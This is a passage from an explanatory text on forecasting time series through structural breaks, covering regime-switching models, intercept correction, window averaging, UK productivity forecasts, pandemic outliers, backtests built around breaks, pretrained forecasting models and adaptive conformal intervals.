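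The estimates are imprecise because there are **few past episodes**. Hamilton counts only 11 postwar US recessions, which together provide about 50 quarters of data. In the statsmodels reproduction, the 95% interval for growth in the low state runs from −0.88% to +0.16% a quarter, so it is uncertain whether output shrinks in that state. The interval for the chance that a recession continues into the next quarter runs from 0.57 to 0.94, which corresponds to an average length of about two quarters to more than four years.

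Hamilton therefore advises letting only a few parameters differ between states, such as average growth and the variance. Some series need both returning states and a permanent break. For example, US growth became less variable in 1984, but the economy has still had recessions since, so a model needs four states to combine expansion or recession with high or low variance. Allowing every move between the four states requires estimating 12 probabilities, while treating the two kinds of change as independent requires only 4.

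It is also hard to tell whether a second state exists. If there is only one, the probabilities of switching have no true value, and the usual test for comparing two models gives misleading results. As with break tests, the analyst can find the right threshold by bootstrap, using series simulated from a single-state model. The estimation can also stop at a local optimum, so the analyst should repeat it from many starting values.

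**Shocks unlike any earlier regime** are the most serious problem. Suppose a lockdown cuts output by 8% in one quarter. The filter would classify the quarter as a recession with near certainty, because −8% is closer to the recession average of −0.5% than to the expansion average of 1%. The forecast for the next quarter would then be the usual recession forecast of −0.13%. If the shops reopen, output may rise by several percent, but neither state allows for growth that fast. Adding a lockdown state afterwards would make the model fit the past, but there would be only one episode from which to estimate how long the next lockdown will last.

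Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, note that switching and smooth-transition models depend on regularities in earlier changes. Forecasting a new kind of break requires timely information about its cause, in a form the model can use. In their example, a 1984 British law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, which changed how much money people wanted to hold. A model based on prices and incomes could not have predicted this change, though someone following the legislation might have.

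They give no clear example of anyone forecasting an economic break this way, and they expect most attempts to fail. They therefore also recommend having a method ready whose forecasts recover quickly after a break.

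## Forecasting after a break

Forecasters rarely predict a break, so they need forecasts that recover from one quickly. They can speed up recovery by giving old data less weight, or by adding the latest forecast error to the next forecast. Both steps make the forecast noisier, so they improve accuracy only if the break is large enough.

### Why the errors keep the same sign

Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, use "forecast failure" for forecasts that are much less accurate than a model's past fit suggests. They argue that its main cause is a level shift missing from the model. Most other faults in a model make forecasts less accurate without biasing them.

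Suppose an ice-cream shop forecasts its daily sales as

100 + 3 × (temperature − 20)

where 20°C is the average temperature. If a rival opens and the 100 drops to 80, the forecast is 20 too high on average, every day, until someone changes it. If customers instead become more sensitive to heat and the 3 becomes a 5, the forecast is too low on hot days and too high on cool ones. These errors may share a sign during a heatwave, but they average out over the season. If the shop had never included temperature at all, its errors would be larger, but they would have been just as large in the past, so the forecasts would be no worse than expected.

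A run of errors with the same sign is therefore a useful warning. If errors are independent and average zero, the chance that eight in a row share a sign is below 1%. After a level shift of two standard deviations, it is 83%.

Clements and Hendry illustrate the difference by simulating two series that affect each other. They changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by 30 to 100 standard deviations of the noise but kept the long-run averages the same, and the plotted series looked almost unchanged. When they moved the averages by only three standard deviations, the change was obvious.

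Clements and Hendry (2010) note exceptions in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*: an earlier shift that the model missed can also bias forecasts, and a changed coefficient sometimes does. For example, if the summer averages 25°C instead of 20°C, the shop's outdated coefficient makes its forecasts 10 too low on average.

Models that return to a long-run average are especially vulnerable. Suppose the museum forecasts next year's attendance, in thousands, as

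100 + 0.5 × (this year's attendance − 100)

If attendance drops to 80 and stays there, the model forecasts 90 every year. Economists used to call the multivariate version of this model an "error-correction" model. Clements and Hendry prefer "equilibrium-correction", because after a shift the model keeps pulling forecasts toward the old equilibrium.

### How much old data to keep

The museum could simply re-estimate its average, but it would have to decide how many of the old years to include. Suppose a series has v₁ observations before a shift of size δ and v₂ after it, with noise of variance σ². If the forecaster averages all of them, the expected squared error of the estimated mean is

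(v₁/(v₁ + v₂))²·δ² + σ²/(v₁ + v₂)

The first term is the squared bias from the old data, and the second is the effect of noise. Using only the new data removes the bias but leaves a noise term of σ²/v₂.

With v₂ = 10 and σ = 1, the new data alone give a squared error of 0.10. Adding 90 old observations cuts it to about 0.06 if δ = 0.25, but raises it to 0.82 if δ = 1. The two choices are equally good when

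δ² = σ²·(1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. Old data therefore help only if the true shift is smaller than one standard error, which is 0.33 here.

Keeping old data can increase the forecast error more than it can reduce it. The error also includes the noise in the next observation, which has a variance of 1 and which the forecaster can't reduce. With that noise included, keeping the old data reduces the typical forecast error by 2% when δ = 0.25 and increases it by 29% when δ = 1. But with only two new observations, discarding the old ones after a false alarm increases the error by 22%.

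The test by Boot and Pick, described in the first section, checks whether a shift is larger than this break-even size. For a shift in the mean on a known date, the test statistic must exceed about 7.0, instead of the usual 3.84. The threshold is even higher when the date is unknown, because the forecaster may cut the data in the wrong place. This is why a standard test found so many more breaks in US data than mattered for forecasting. But a forecaster who expects large shifts may reasonably discard old data on weaker evidence, since the loss from missing one is so much greater.

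### Weights and averages over windows

Forecasters can also keep the old data and give them less weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) worked out the weights that minimise the expected squared forecast error. For a shift in the mean, each new observation should have

1 + v₁·δ²/σ²

times the weight of an old one. In the example, that is 6.6 times if δ = 0.25 and 91 times if δ = 1. But the forecaster needs to know the date and size of the shift, and both are hard to estimate when it is recent.

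Averaging over estimation windows avoids this problem. The forecaster makes one forecast from the latest few observations, another from a slightly longer stretch and so on up to the whole series, and then averages them. Newer observations are in more of the windows, so they get more weight. If the windows range from 1 to 100 observations, the newest observation has a weight of 5.2%, the tenth newest 2.4% and the fiftieth newest 0.7%. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich get nearly the same weights by treating every break date as equally likely and averaging the ideal weights over all of them.

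The table gives the expected squared error of the estimated mean for 100 observations, with a shift ten periods before the end and σ = 1.

| Method | No shift | δ = 0.25 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 observations | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Last 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Last 20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Average over all windows | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
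| Ideal weights | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Averaging over windows loses little accuracy when nothing has changed and does well after a small shift. It adapts slowly after a large shift, because the old data still have two thirds of the weight ten periods later. Exponential smoothing adapts faster, but its forecasts are noisier when the series is stable.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) compared several ways to choose a window, including estimating the best length and testing different lengths on held-back data. *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) reports that Pesaran and Timmermann concluded that averaging over windows was reasonably accurate and robust.

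### UK productivity after 2008

The UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), gave too much weight to old data for years. On the figures available in 2025, output per hour grew by about 2.2% a year before the 2008 financial crisis and about 0.5% a year after it. The OBR repeatedly forecast that growth would recover toward its old rate, and growth repeatedly fell short of the forecasts. Forecasting annual growth of 2.2% when the true rate is 0.5% overstates output per hour by nearly 9% after five years.

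By March 2025 the OBR was assuming medium-term growth of about 1.25%, roughly halfway between the two rates. Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025) also shows an average with 70% of the weight on the post-crisis decade, which is about 1.0%. The OBR moved close to that figure in November 2025, when it forecast that growth would rise from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*).

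Even a 30% weight on the old decade is high if the change is permanent. Suppose growth in a single year typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, and there are ten years of data on each side of the break. If average growth fell from 2.2% to 0.5%, the ideal weight on the old decade is about 7%. A weight of 30% would be right only if growth had fallen by about half a percentage point, and 50% only if it had not fallen at all.

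A higher weight makes sense if the old growth rate might return. The forecast is then an average over two regimes, like the museum's forecast of 85,000.

In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) revised its estimates of past productivity growth, using a new way of measuring working hours. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* explains that the new estimates put growth from 2007 to 2019 at 1.0% a year, twice the previous figure, because people had produced the same output in fewer hours than previously estimated. The OBR's assumption had looked high compared with the post-crisis average, but now looked slightly low.

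The revision shrinks the break but does not remove it. Van Reenen (2026), in *Budget 2026*, notes that post-crisis growth is still only about half the pre-crisis average. With a fall of one point instead of 1.7, the ideal weight on the old decade rises from 7% to about 16%. A forecaster who had fully adjusted to the old figures would have overcorrected.

In its latest forecast, published on 28 October, the OBR kept its medium-term assumption for total factor productivity, which is the part of output that hours worked and capital do not explain. OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) calls this a "highly uncertain judgement" and notes that even past growth rates are uncertain. The OBR did raise its estimate of the economy's current capacity in response to stronger recent GDP growth, so it treated that growth as a level shift rather than a change in the productivity trend.

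The choice has large consequences for the government's budget. The OBR estimates that annual borrowing could be £50 billion lower if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than forecast, and £40 billion higher if it grew half a point slower.

### Adding the last error to the next forecast

Intercept correction can work after one observation, while re-estimating a mean takes several. The forecaster adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the museum's model predicted 100 and attendance was 80, the forecaster lowers the model's next forecast by 20.

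For a model of the form y = θ + β·x, the corrected forecast is

θ + β·x(T + 1) + [y(T) − θ − β·x(T)] = y(T) + β·[x(T + 1) − x(T)]

The intercept θ cancels out, so an out-of-date value for it doesn't matter. The right-hand side is a differenced forecast, which starts from the latest value and uses the model only to predict the change. The two methods are therefore the same in this case.

If the series is a constant plus noise with variance σ², the corrected forecast is the last value. Its error contains the noise from two periods and so has a variance of 2σ². After the mean shifts by δ, a forecast from the old mean has an expected squared error of σ² + δ². The last value is therefore the better forecast only when the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise.

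For the museum, with σ = 5 and a lasting fall of 20, the typical error is 7.1 with the correction and 20.6 without it. For a fall of 3, it is 7.1 with the correction and 5.8 without. Averaging the last k errors after the shift reduces the noise and lowers the break-even point to δ² = σ²/k, but the forecaster has to wait k periods for the full benefit.

A double-differenced forecast also extends the last change. If attendance goes from 100 to 80, the next forecast is 60. This method adapts to a new slope as well as a new level, but it overshoots after a jump and is much noisier. The table shows the museum's forecasts in thousands. Actual attendance after the fall is exactly 80.

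| Forecast | After one year at 80 | After two years at 80 | Typical error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old average | 100 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Last value | 80 | 80 | 7.1 |
| Last value plus last change | 60 | 80 | 12.2 |

Clements and Hendry show the benefit of differencing with a model of the UK money supply. After the 1984 law described in the previous section, people wanted to hold more money in current accounts because these now paid interest, which the model left out. Its quarterly forecasts from 1985 to 1989 were repeatedly for falls in the inflation-adjusted money supply, during its fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes were outside the 95% prediction intervals. Differencing the same estimated model removed the bias.

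Differencing suits short horizons best. Clements and Hendry describe a study of the Norwegian central bank's model in which the bank's own forecasts were the most accurate over a single stretch of 12 quarters, and double-differenced forecasts were the least accurate. When the researchers divided the same period into three and started new forecasts in each part, the double-differenced forecasts did best. More of these shorter forecasts started after a shift, and the noise had less time to build up.

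Corrections make a forecast worse when the last error was temporary. If a flood closed part of the museum for a year, the model's uncorrected forecast of 100 is right and the corrected forecast of 80 is wrong. The same applies if 80 was a counting mistake. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) points out that a break and a measurement error look the same in a single observation but call for opposite responses. It also warns against correcting a regime-switching model, which may already allow for a return.

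### The 2008 recession

Castle and colleagues tested these methods on UK data from the 2008 recession. They estimated each model on data up to the end of 2007 and forecast annual GDP growth one quarter ahead until mid-2011. They ran a similar test on the unemployment rate, forecasting one year ahead from 2009 to 2014. The vector autoregression (VAR) in the table forecasts several series from their own and each other's past values. All figures are in percentage points.

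| Forecast | GDP growth: average overestimate | GDP growth: RMSE | Unemployment: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of GDP's own past | 1.13 | 1.65 | – |
| Same model plus last error | 0.10 | 0.98 | – |
| VAR | 1.21 | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| Differenced VAR | 0.02 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Last value | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Last value plus last change | 0.03 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Average of all the forecasts | 0.44 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

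For GDP, adding the last error reduced the simple model's RMSE by 40%, and differencing reduced the VAR's by 44%. Differencing moved the VAR from among the worst methods to among the best without changing its estimated coefficients. A forecaster may therefore not need to replace a model that fails after a break.

The last-value forecast had almost no bias but was hardly more accurate than the uncorrected model. It was always a quarter late, so it was too high while growth fell and too low while growth recovered, and these errors cancelled out on average. A small average error is therefore not enough to show that a method handles a break well.

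The corrections made unemployment forecasts worse. Differencing raised the VAR's RMSE by 22%. Output fell about 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and the model's usual relationship between unemployment, interest rates and growth held. With no level shift to remove, the corrections only added noise. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, the robust forecasts did best.

The samples are small, with 13 or 14 forecasts for GDP and six for unemployment. For GDP, the researchers also used figures published in July 2011, not the first estimates available at the time. Still, the contrast fits the theory. Forecasters also face a difficult choice, because nobody knew in 2008 which of the two series would shift.

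### Is it worth waiting for an alarm?

A forecaster can use all the data until a monitor signals a break, and only then change method. Eklund and colleagues tested this with a version of CUSUM as the monitor. In their method, the forecaster waits five periods after an alarm to collect data, then gradually moves from a model of the whole series to one fitted only to data since the alarm.

They first ran simulations with one break and made forecasts for up to 40 periods after it. When the intercept jumped from 0 to 1.6, monitoring reduced the RMSE by 9% compared with always using all the data, averaging over windows reduced it by 21%, and using only the last 20 observations reduced it by 32%. When nothing changed, monitoring made no difference, averaging increased the RMSE by 1%, and the short window increased it by 9%.

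They then forecast 94 UK and 97 US quarterly series one quarter ahead. The table shows the average RMSE relative to a model fitted to all past data, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Method | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Last 40 quarters | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over windows | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
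| Exponential weights, 5% decay | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Exponential weights, 10–30% decay | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.31 |

Monitoring helped very little, because by the time the monitor detects a break and enough new data have arrived, a forecaster who averages over windows has already been adapting for many periods. The monitor can also miss a shift altogether.

Averaging over windows did best overall, but its gains were much larger for the UK series than for the US ones. A standard test found breaks in 33 of the UK series and only six of the US series. Giving recent data too much weight was worse than ignoring breaks, as the last row shows.

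An advantage of monitoring is that it rarely makes forecasts much worse. For UK series from 2000 to 2008, its RMSE was at worst 4% higher than that of the model using all the data, compared with 30% higher for averaging over windows. A company that needs to avoid even one very bad forecast might accept monitoring's smaller average gains.

More elaborate models do not clearly do better, as the comparison by Bauwens and colleagues in the previous section showed.

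### What to do with the pandemic months

The pandemic produced a few months of extreme data in economic series that mostly returned to normal. Treating these months as ordinary data can badly distort a model's estimates, even when the model is fitted to decades of history.

Suppose a country's quarterly growth, measured from its average, follows

growth(t) = 0.3 × growth(t − 1) + noise

with noise of one percentage point. After 200 normal quarters, growth is −20 in one quarter, +16 in the next and +1 in the one after. A standard regression on all the data now estimates the coefficient as −0.27 instead of 0.3. The model would predict below-average growth after every good quarter, because of a single collapse and rebound.

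Schorfheide and Song (2021) dropped the extreme months when estimating a VAR for the US economy and otherwise left the model unchanged. Its forecasts for the second quarter of 2020 were poor, but later ones were about as accurate as the median forecast in a survey of professionals. They concluded that dropping a few months was a promising alternative to complicated models of outliers. The forecaster can leave the latest data out of the estimation and still use them as the starting point for forecasts.

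Lenza and Primiceri (2022) instead kept the months but let the variance of the shocks rise. In their model, the shocks in March, April and May 2020 each have their own scale, estimated from the data, and the scale then fades back toward normal. An observation with noise 20 times the usual size gets 1/400 of the usual weight. In the example, giving the three unusual quarters this weight produces a coefficient of 0.29, almost the same as the 0.30 from dropping them.

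The two sides therefore largely agree about coefficients. Lenza and Primiceri accept that dropping the pandemic months may be fine for estimating the coefficients, but they object that it makes forecasts look far too certain. If a forecaster at the end of 2020 expects next quarter's shocks to be three times their normal size, the 80% interval for growth should be about ±3.8 points, but a model that has dropped the pandemic data gives ±1.3.

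This difference mattered most during the disruption. Once shocks return to normal size, the two methods give nearly the same interval. Neither accounts for another pandemic unless the forecaster adds one to the simulated futures.

Both methods also assume that the economy's normal behaviour was the same afterwards as before. That may be reasonable for total output but wrong for rail travel or office rents, where home working caused a lasting change. For those series, the forecaster also needs a step variable or one of the methods above that give recent data more weight.

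## Testing whether a method copes with breaks

A method can have the lowest average error in a test and still be a poor choice after a break, because few of the test forecasts come after one. The forecaster therefore has to score the post-break forecasts separately. Adding artificial breaks to a series also helps show why a method fails. Researchers have recently run both kinds of test on large pretrained forecasting models, with mixed results.

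### A backtest built around breaks

In a backtest, the forecaster goes back to many past dates, makes the forecast that the method would have made on each, and compares it with what followed. A backtest for breaks has four steps:

1. Choose forecast origins at regular intervals, such as every week, so that some fall soon after each break.
2. At each origin, give the method only the data published by then, and repeat the whole analysis, including any search for breaks and choice of settings.
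3. Record the point forecast and the prediction interval.
4. Once all the forecasts are fixed, date the breaks from the full series and group the errors by the time from the break to the origin.

The forecaster can safely use hindsight to group the errors, because the forecasts have already been made. Forecasts that were made before a break but cover dates after it need their own group, since no method that uses only the series could have anticipated the break.

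A test's results can depend on its forecast origins, the dates from which forecasts start. When Taylor and Letham made forecasts from three past dates, an automatic ARIMA method was prone to large trend errors if the trend had changed near the origin. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that tests of pretrained models typically use many series but only one origin for each. Such a test includes forecasts that start soon after a break only by chance.

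Ten forecasts after the same break are closer to one observation than to ten. Adding series helps little if they all broke in March 2020. Even with ten separate breaks, one of two equally good methods would beat the other after at least eight of them 11% of the time.

### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a library lends an average of 100 books a day, with noise of standard deviation 5, until a new branch opens nearby and the average falls permanently to 80. A forecaster compares two methods on 200 one-day-ahead forecasts. One predicts the average of the last 20 days, and the other repeats the previous day's value. The table shows the expected results, with intervals sized for the noise before the drop.

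| | 20-day average | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all 200 forecasts | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Average error, first ten forecasts made after the drop | 14.5 | 5.6 |
| Average overestimate, same ten forecasts | 14.5 | 0 |
| Coverage of 80% intervals, all 200 forecasts | 75% | 80% |
| Coverage of 80% intervals, same ten forecasts | 9% | 80% |

The 20-day average has a 16% lower error overall, but its error is two and a half times as large just after the drop. Its overall coverage of 75% also looks almost acceptable. Overall figures can hide failures in real tests too. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) cites a study of traffic speeds in which an overall error of 3 mph concealed errors near 11 mph at transitions.

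Bias, the average overestimate, shows whether a method is still forecasting the old level. A test should also compare coverage before and after the break, because methods with similar errors can differ widely in coverage, as the step and the S-curve did in Airbnb's test.

A further measure is recovery time. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it as

TTR = min{k ≥ 1 : E(T + k) ≤ E₀}

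where T is the date of the break, E(T + k) is the error k periods later and E₀ is the average error in a stable period before the break. This definition is fragile, because one lucky forecast counts as recovery. For the 20-day average, there is about a one-in-three chance of that within ten days, while the forecasts are still at least 10 books too high on average. Averaging the errors over many breaks before applying the rule avoids this. The forecaster should also report the errors themselves, because a method with a large normal error has less to recover.

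The test should also include outliers, to show how strongly each method reacts to false breaks. If a storm cuts lending by 20 for one day, the last-value forecast for the next day is 20 too low. The 20-day average is only 1 too low, but it stays that way for 20 days.

Every comparison needs simple baselines, such as a forecast that repeats the last observed value. For a seasonal series, a second baseline should repeat the value from the same season a year earlier, though it takes a full year to recover from a level shift. A more complicated method that does worse than both after breaks is hard to justify.

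Many studies report the MASE, which divides a method's average error by the average error of one of these baselines on past data. A jump in the past data increases the divisor and so makes every method look better. MASE scores can therefore mislead a forecaster who compares series with and without breaks.

### Injected breaks

In an injected-break test, the researcher adds a break of known size and date to a series and leaves everything else unchanged. SynForecast, an open-source library from the forecasting software company Nixtla, offers breaks in level, trend and variance. A level break tests whether forecasts move to the new baseline, a trend break tests whether they follow the new direction, and a variance break tests whether the prediction interval changes width.

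In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) generated monthly series of 144 observations and made a copy of each with one level shift, three times the typical standard deviation of the series. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months of both versions. AutoETS is an automatic form of exponential smoothing, and NHITS is a neural network that here used only the preceding 18 months. The table shows each method's MASE without the break and how much the break added to it, using the same divisor for both versions.

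| | Seasonal last value | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASE with no break | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Added by a break 36 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Added by a break 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| Added by a break 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| Added by a break 6 months into the forecast | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

NHITS was the most accurate method without a break, but six months after a break its error was more than twice that of AutoETS. Three years after the break, its accuracy had almost fully recovered because its 18-month input no longer contained any data from before the break. AutoETS used the whole history, so its error was still slightly higher than it would have been without the break.

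The seasonal baseline has a larger error soon after the break because more of its forecasts repeat a month from the old level. Six months after the break, 12 of its 18 forecasts do so, and the added error is 1.14. One month after, 17 do, and the added error is 1.62. The added error is almost exactly proportional to the number of these forecasts.

Good results on injected breaks may not carry over to real series. A lockdown, for example, can change a series' level, weekly pattern and noise at once, then partly reverse. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested whether several kinds of simulated series, including some with breaks, could predict how Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 would compare with automatic ARIMA on 1,000 real monthly series. They based each prediction on the ten simulated series most similar to the real one, and the correlation with the actual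 results was only 0.06. An injected-break test is therefore better for finding a weakness than for choosing a method for a particular series.

### Pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model is a large neural network trained on many series. It forecasts a new series from that series' recent history, called the context, without refitting. Well-known examples are Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai.

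Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, on simulated series whose level jumped by ten times the noise. The jump came 70% of the way through histories of 24 to 200 observations, and the methods forecast the next 12 periods. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the classical methods and had much better intervals. Its 80% intervals covered 83–89% of outcomes, while the classical ones covered 97–100% and were about twice as wide. The jump had inflated the classical methods' estimates of ordinary noise, much as the shop's drop in sales made Prophet's intervals too wide. But even the shortest series had about seven observations after the jump, so the test shows little about how the methods perform in the first few periods after a break.

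TimesFM-3 had no such advantage on real data. For 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, its average MASE was 0.607, compared with 0.540 for automatic ARIMA, though the difference was not statistically significant. A few large errors raised TimesFM-3's average because it extended some recent movements much too far, including the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. Prophet makes a similar mistake when it continues a false ramp.

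*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) reports forecast errors separately for each period. It forecasts New Zealand's annual GDP growth one quarter ahead, adding one quarter of data at a time. The table shows the MASE, which is comparable only within a column because its divisor changes between periods.

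| Method | 2017–19 | 2020–22 | 2023 to Q3 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| ARIMA | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.71 |
| TimeGPT | 0.95 | 0.82 | 2.52 |
| Chronos (small) | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Moirai (base) | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that pretrained models recover faster than classical ones. Chronos and Moirai did recover faster than ARIMA, but after the pandemic, simply repeating the last value was more accurate than both Chronos and TimeGPT, Nixtla's pretrained model. Moirai did best throughout, although its lead over ARIMA and the last-value forecast in the final seven quarters was not statistically significant. Its low error in 2020–22 also needs an explanation, because no model could have predicted a lockdown from past GDP alone.

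Another trap for testers is that many pretrained models rescale their input. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of the context, divides by its standard deviation, makes a forecast and then reverses both steps. For any a > 0 and any b, the forecast f therefore satisfies

f(a·x + b) = a·f(x) + b

Adding 1,000 to the whole series raises the forecast by 1,000 and leaves the error unchanged. A level shift tests the method only if it falls inside the context, where the mean and standard deviation mix old and new data. Bishi and colleagues found that the measured size of a shift did not reliably predict how much it harmed forecasts from Chronos-2 and TimesFM. In one traffic dataset, the change from weekdays to weekends was the smallest shift by their main measure, but it raised the error by up to 29%. They excluded forecasts that crossed from one condition to the other, so they did not measure recovery.

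None of these three studies included Prophet, so they do not show whether a pretrained model would handle a break better than Prophet does.

**Context length** involves the same trade-off as the estimation window. On ordinary monthly series, Ebrahim and colleagues found that cutting TimesFM-3's context to 24 months raised its error by 13%, while cutting the context to 48 months raised the error by only 3%. Four years after a break, a forecaster might therefore discard the pre-break data with little loss of accuracy. Soon after a break, it makes sense to backtest both a short and a long context.

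Giving the model the date of the break can also help. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small networks on artificial sequences of 30 observations with one break. Networks that were not given the date recovered more slowly than those that were, but they nearly matched a Bayesian average over all possible dates, which is the best strategy when the date is unknown. Dudley and colleagues also gave change dates to an existing pretrained model, which improved its forecasts of infectious disease and of market volatility around US interest-rate announcements without retraining.

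### Test series in the training data

A backtest of a pretrained model is fair only if the model has not already learned from the outcomes. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets used with 22 models and found that only 6% had never been part of any model's training data. Information about the outcomes can also leak indirectly through related data. A model trained on German share prices from early 2020 has learned the shape and timing of the pandemic crash, which could help it predict American share prices for the same weeks. Moirai came out in 2024, so pandemic data from other countries may have helped it forecast New Zealand's GDP.

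Leakage does not always have a large effect. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared Chronos's forecasts for rain gauges in its training data with its forecasts for similar gauges outside it. Any advantage from training on a gauge was probably below 6%. When they added copies of series to the training data of several models, most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before their fit measurably improved. These results are only partly reassuring for tests on breaks. They estimate that Chronos's training included each day of a gauge's record about once. The collapse of early 2020, by contrast, appears in a great many series.

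The safest remedy is to test on data from after the model's training cutoff, as *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends. The forecaster should compare the model with baselines on the same data, not with the model's own scores on older data, because newer data can be easier to forecast for reasons unrelated to leakage, as Yang and colleagues found with recent rainfall.

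Simulated series avoid direct leakage, but a model may still have trained on similar artificial breaks. Ebrahim and colleagues could not measure how much such training helped TimesFM-3.

### Intervals that widen after a miss

A conformal interval takes its width from past forecast errors. For 80% coverage, it extends on each side of the forecast by the distance that 80% of past errors stayed within. After a break, those errors are a poor guide. Gibbs and Candès proposed a correction in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), which changes the target after every observation:

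α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ·(α − miss(t))

Here α is the desired share of misses, 0.2 for an 80% interval, and miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The next interval extends just far enough from the forecast to cover a share 1 − α(t + 1) of past errors. The step size γ controls how quickly α(t) changes.

With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. Suppose the library applies this to its 20-day average, using errors from before the drop. The interval starts at ±6.6 books and widens to ±10.5 after four misses in a row, but the forecast is still 16 books too high, so the interval misses a fifth time. α(t) is then zero, and the interval must contain every possible value.

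In the long run, the share of misses must approach the target. Adding up the updates over N forecasts shows that the share of misses differs from α by exactly the total change in α(t), divided by γN. Since α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, the difference here is at most 0.85/(0.05·N), or 17/N. After 1,000 forecasts, the share of misses is between 18.3% and 21.7%. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires no assumption about how the data arise, but does require that the program never restrict α(t). A program that caps the width of its intervals can lose the guarantee.

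The method does not correct the forecast, which remains too high until the 20-day average adapts. It also does not guarantee coverage just after a break, because average coverage can still be right if overly wide intervals later offset a run of misses. With forecasts 12 months ahead, the first miss caused by a break may not be known until the break happens, and forecasts already issued for the following months cannot change.

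Later versions are designed to react faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adapts to changes in the size of the shift and gives bounds on coverage over shorter periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) is meant to restore coverage soon after a shift. Both methods respond only after a shift. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) instead adjusts the intervals in advance, but this works only if the user has a model that can predict the shift.

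### Common errors

**Tuning on a period with no break** favours methods that adapt slowly. On stable days at the library, the average error is 4.4 with a 5-day average, 4.1 with a 20-day average and 4.0 with a 100-day average. A forecaster who tunes on those days will choose the 100-day average, although its error is only about 2% lower than that of the 20-day average. Fifty days after the drop, its forecast will still be 10 books too high. The tuning period should contain breaks, and the final test should use different ones.

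**Testing on revised data** gives the method information that nobody had at the time. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues note that revisions to early GDP figures sometimes reverse the sign of reported growth. A backtest should use the figures as first published, which many statistical agencies archive. If no archive exists, the forecaster can at least start saving each release.

**Dating the break with hindsight** gives a method information it would not have had at the time. If a backtest adds a step variable the day after a shift of one standard deviation, it ignores the roughly ten periods CUSUM would have needed to detect the shift. If a law is announced in advance, the forecaster may use the true date from the day of the announcement, but not an estimate of the law's effect based on later data.
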